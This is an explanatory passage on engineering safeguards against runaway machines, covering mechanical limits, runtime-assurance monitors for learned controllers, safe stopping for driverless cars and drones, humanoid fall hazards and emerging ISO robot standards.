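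A mechanical block works without measuring the arm's position. If the runaway arm starts at zero and has a block at 45 degrees, it hits the block after three-quarters of a second, 15 degrees past its target. DGUV says that robots must at least allow for a mechanical block on the joint with the largest range of movement, but that new installations mostly use safety-rated software limits. Software limits are easier to adjust, but they depend on position readings, so they need redundant sensors and circuits.

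Blocks and posts can also create new crushing points, as the safety pole did in the 1984 death at the die-casting plant. Saito and colleagues' measures for shared workspaces include half a metre of clearance between the robot's range of movement and anything solid. Where there is no room for that, the employer must add other protection.

The main safeguard for most factory robots is still keeping them separate from people. OSHA describes fences, gates that stop the robot when someone opens them, light curtains, pressure-sensitive mats and scanners. These protect people equally well from runaway and normal movements, without anyone having to recognise a fault.

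If people and robots must share a space, designers can limit the robot's force instead. OSHA distinguishes a blow to a hand that can move away from pressure on a hand trapped against a table. Under American guidance, each has its own limit, intended to avoid pain, and robots should not touch the face or throat. A force-limited arm can still go out of control, and although it should do little harm if it is holding a sponge, the limit gives much less protection if it is holding a knife.

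### A simple monitor over a complex controller

Engineers can't fully inspect a learned controller, but they can restrict what it is able to do. In runtime assurance, also known as the Simplex design, a simple monitor watches the complex controller and replaces it with a simple fallback before the machine crosses a safety boundary. For a driverless car approaching an obstacle, it works like this:

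1. The learned controller proposes a command, such as "keep going at 20 metres per second".
2. The monitor measures the car's speed and the distance to the obstacle with its own sensors.
3. It calculates how much distance the car would need if the fallback took over at the next check.
4. If there is enough room, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise the fallback brakes the car.
5. The fallback stays in charge until the car has stopped and someone, or a separate check, has confirmed that it can continue.

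The distance in the third step is:

switching distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate) + margin

The delay includes the time until the next check and the time the brakes take to respond. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour) covers 8 metres during a delay of 0.4 seconds, then 40 metres while slowing by 5 metres per second each second. Adding a margin of 2 metres gives 50 metres. The table also gives the result for a slippery road on which the car brakes half as hard.

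| Speed | Dry road | Slippery road |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 16 m | 26 m |
| 20 m/s | 50 m | 90 m |
| 30 m/s | 104 m | 194 m |

The formula assumes that the car holds its speed during the delay. If the learned controller is accelerating the car by 2 metres per second every second when the fault occurs, the car needs 53 metres on the dry road instead of 50. A designer worried about runaways should use the larger figure.

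Engineers can check the monitor and the fallback with the older methods of hazard analysis, as they can with the walking robot's distance sensor. But the monitor can only enforce a boundary it can measure. When Waymo's cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes, the road ahead may well have been clear. In that case, a monitor that checked only for solid obstacles would not have stopped them.

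A monitor that can overrule the main controller can itself cause a runaway, as the stall protection did on Qantas Flight 72. It therefore needs at least as much protection against false readings as the controller it supervises.

Too much caution also causes problems. If the designers use the slippery-road distance in all weather, the car needs 90 clear metres ahead at 20 metres per second. City traffic would rarely leave that much room, so the fallback would repeatedly brake unnecessarily, and the drivers behind would have to react each time.

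### Where a driverless car can stop

Where a car ends up after a fallback matters as much as when the fallback starts. Engineers call the end state a minimal risk condition, which means it is stable and the remaining risk is acceptable. For a driverless car, that usually means being stopped out of traffic. Depending on what has failed, the car might leave at the next exit, pull onto the shoulder, or brake in its lane.

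Braking in the lane is the easiest way for a driverless car to stop, but it relies most heavily on other road users to avoid a collision. A driver following at 30 metres per second who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 120 metres to stop. If the driverless car halts just past a bend where drivers can see only 80 metres ahead, those travelling at that speed cannot stop in time, so the car's safe state endangers them. On a quiet street with a 30 km/h limit, the same stop might cause nothing worse than a queue.

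Pulling onto the shoulder is better, but the car must be able to steer, brake and sense its surroundings for several more seconds. The fallback therefore needs its own computer, power supply and sensors, or at least a recently stored path to the shoulder.

The fallback also won't start if the car does not detect a problem. The Waymo that tried to get around the patrol cars on Interstate 280 kept driving when it should have stopped behind the other traffic. In cases like this, a remote employee with the authority to order a stop is a useful second safeguard if someone is watching or the police can reach the company quickly.

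### Drones that lose their link

A drone that loses its radio link normally follows a procedure its operator chose before the flight. It might hover for a few seconds in case the link returns, climb above nearby obstacles, fly back to its starting point and land. The operator can no longer command the drone, but it is not a runaway as long as it follows the procedure.

Returning to the starting point can still be a bad plan. A drone that flies at 15 metres per second through still air needs 200 seconds to return from 3 kilometres away. Against a headwind of 10 metres per second it needs 600 seconds, or 10 minutes, so a drone with only five minutes of charge comes down on the way. The drone may also have taken off from a boat that has since moved.

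A geofence is a virtual boundary that the drone's software prevents it from crossing. Like the car's monitor, the software must act early enough for the drone to turn or brake before it reaches the boundary. It also has the same weakness as the robot arm. If the position reading freezes at a point inside the boundary, the software detects no violation, however far the drone flies.

Flight termination deals with that case. A separate device, ideally with its own battery and radio, cuts the motors and may also release a parachute. This is a category 0 stop in the air, so the drone falls, and the operator has to keep people away from anywhere it could land. Without air resistance, a drone moving at 15 metres per second at a height of 100 metres would fall for 4.5 seconds and land 68 metres further on. Under a parachute that descends at 5 metres per second, it would fall for 20 seconds and drift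 160 metres in a wind of 8 metres per second.

The parachute makes the impact much gentler, but in a strong wind it more than doubles the distance the operator has to keep clear, which matters for SORA's containment requirements. Operators have little public evidence on how often these measures work, and they also lack real data on flyaways.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Cutting the power to a two-legged robot creates a new hazard. If a 70-kilogram robot collapses and its centre of mass drops 0.7 metres, it releases:

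70 × 9.81 × 0.7 ≈ 480 joules

That is more than six times the energy of the falling casting. The 70-kilogram figure is realistic, since *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) gives the average humanoid as 66 kilograms and 163 centimetres tall. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* reports that some now weigh nearly 200 pounds (91 kilograms). Manufacturers told the reporter that they knew of no one killed or seriously hurt by a humanoid.

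A balancing robot may still topple if its joints are locked, because they freeze in whatever pose it was in. A robot in mid-stride usually has to put its foot down before it can stand still, so an abrupt stop can cause the fall it was supposed to prevent. Standards assume that a machine is safe without power, but a balancing robot is safe only while its controller works, a mismatch that Ding and colleagues call the "fail-passive gap".

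In the experimental cell, the humanoid robot's balancing software takes the place of two contactors, the switches that cut the power in a conventional emergency stop. In the conventional stop used for comparison, the two contactors together fail dangerously about once in 690 million hours, but nobody has established how often the balancing software fails. The light curtain and safety controller in front of the software can meet the highest performance level, but that rating doesn't cover whether the robot will stay on its feet.

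Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the robot's balanced halt to a category 1 stop. Category 2 seems closer, because the motors stay on to keep the robot upright. DGUV accepts category 2 for protective stops only if the machine monitors its standstill. On an ordinary arm, such a monitor cuts the power when it detects movement, which would make a humanoid fall over.

They also put the worst-case response time, from the moment someone breaks the light curtain, at about 1.1 seconds, assuming the radio works normally. If the radio fails and the watchdog has to trigger the stop, the longest times in their table add up to 1.27 seconds, close to the slowest of their 12 trials. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second, the speed used in the standard for placing light curtains, covers about 2 metres in that time. The cell measures only 3 by 1.5 metres, so the curtain would have to stand well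 outside it, or the robot would have to stay away from the open side.

Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to predict whether a G1 robot could stop safely from its current state. They recorded the robot as it worked, replayed moments from the recordings in a simulator and triggered a stop at each one. Most failures were upper-body collisions during the stop, while the legs stayed still. The aim, as in runtime assurance, is to stop the robot before it enters a state from which it can't stop safely, but here the monitor is itself learned.

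On five new recordings from the real robot, the monitor recognised 94.1% of the unsafe states but only 70.0% of the safe ones. With a stricter threshold in simulation, it recognised over 99% of unsafe states but only 62% of safe ones. On floors with more grip than those used in training, it recognised about 75% of unsafe states instead of 89%.

Sun and colleagues are too generous in arguing that a detection rate above 99% satisfies SIL 2, a safety rating that robot standards treat as an alternative to performance level d. The monitor did not reach 99% on the real recordings, and the rating also depends on how often the hardware fails and how well developers prevent design errors. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the monitor, later wrote that it gives probabilistic confidence, not a certifiable guarantee.

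Some falls are unavoidable, so another approach is to control them. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) describes software that selects whether a robot should try to stay upright or fall in a controlled way when someone presses the stop button. In simulation, the robot stopped successfully from 96.4% of 179,650 starting positions. It failed from about 6,500, so it also needs to be able to fall in a controlled way.

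Some manufacturers change the machine instead. The founder of Neura Robotics told Mint that its 80-kilogram robot tries to regain its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself. This should protect someone standing a metre away, but not a child holding the robot's leg. Dexmate puts its robot on a wheeled base with the battery low down, so that it stays upright without power. This seems the better solution for work on flat warehouse floors, since the robot can use the same category 0 stop as any other machine. Agility's two-legged robots already work in a car-parts factory, but inside a plastic enclosure.

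### The new robot standards

ISO (2025) published the third edition of ISO 10218-1, the main standard for industrial robots, in February 2025. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the 2011 edition required a few safety functions, while the new one requires more than 20. The new edition covers most of the safeguards for robot arms described above, including limits on speed, stopping time, stopping distance and movement. It also sets requirements for cybersecurity and for moving a robot without drive power, which could help rescuers free someone trapped by an arm.

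The standard applies to workplaces that are closed to the public, so it doesn't cover a restaurant robot. It also doesn't solve the problem of balance. Prather and Keller found that specialised robot safety standards are generally written for robots with a fixed or stable base. The one exception was an American standard for mobile robots, which covers tipping only when a heavy or badly placed load causes it.

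ISO is writing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) reports that ISO approved the project in May 2025, that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and that they aim to publish the standard around May 2028. By mid-2026 the draft had reached the committee stage, in which the committee reviews and can still change the text.

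Even the finished standard will not cover many of the robots that ordinary people meet. ISO excludes robots used outside industrial workplaces and robots whose speed and direction only an operator controls. The parcel-carrying robot in the pedestrian street would be excluded for the first reason and perhaps for the second.

The committee also lacks agreed ways of testing balance. Prather and Keller point out that failures per hour are a poor measure of balance, because a robot with no broken parts may fall on one floor and stay upright on another. They suggest measuring success rates under defined conditions, much as car makers do for automated driving. Research may help less than it could, since most of the 121 studies reviewed in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) concerned physical safety, and fewer dealt with standards.

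### Shared parts, distant buttons and false alarms

A second safeguard adds much less protection if the same fault can disable both. Suppose each of two stop circuits fails once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both circuits fail once in a million attempts. But if 10% of failures affect both, perhaps because they share a power supply, both fail about once in 10,000 attempts, or 100 times as often. Ding and colleagues use 10% as a cautious assumption for well-separated safety circuits, so the share could be higher in a cheap consumer robot.

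This is a reason to be cautious about combining safety software with the robot's other software. Nvidia has announced a safety system for humanoids in which, according to one of its directors, the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" exchange information often and can run together. The exchange could help the robot recognise complicated dangers, but it also gives the two systems more ways to fail together. The robot therefore still needs a basic stop that depends on neither.

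The stop must also be within reach. If the only stop for a restaurant robot is a button in a phone app, an employee has to find the phone, unlock it, open the app and wait for a connection while the robot seems out of control, as the one in Cupertino did. This might take ten seconds, compared with about one for a button on the robot's back. The command may then go through the same computer that is causing the trouble. An app is a poor choice as the only stop, though it is fine as an additional one.

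False alarms can make an otherwise effective safeguard unusable. If one in 100 of the humanoid's states were unsafe, the monitor by Sun and colleagues would raise about 94 correct alarms and 2,970 false ones in 10,000 checks. A factory could not run the robot with that many false alarms, so its managers would relax the threshold or switch the monitor off. Sun and colleagues had also not yet connected the monitor to anything that stops the robot.

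Fryman warned of the same problem with ordinary emergency stops. If a single button halts a whole production line and restarting takes a long time, workers who only need to clear a jam will look for ways around it. The remedy is a separate stop for routine access that halts only nearby machines and resets quickly.

Workers sometimes need to bypass an emergency stop. A robot's handheld programming unit, for example, has an emergency stop, so unplugging the unit would halt the whole installation. Designers add a button that bypasses this stop while someone moves the plug. DGUV warns that the button can stick or that workers may wedge it down for convenience, and recommends a timer that ends the bypass after a few minutes.
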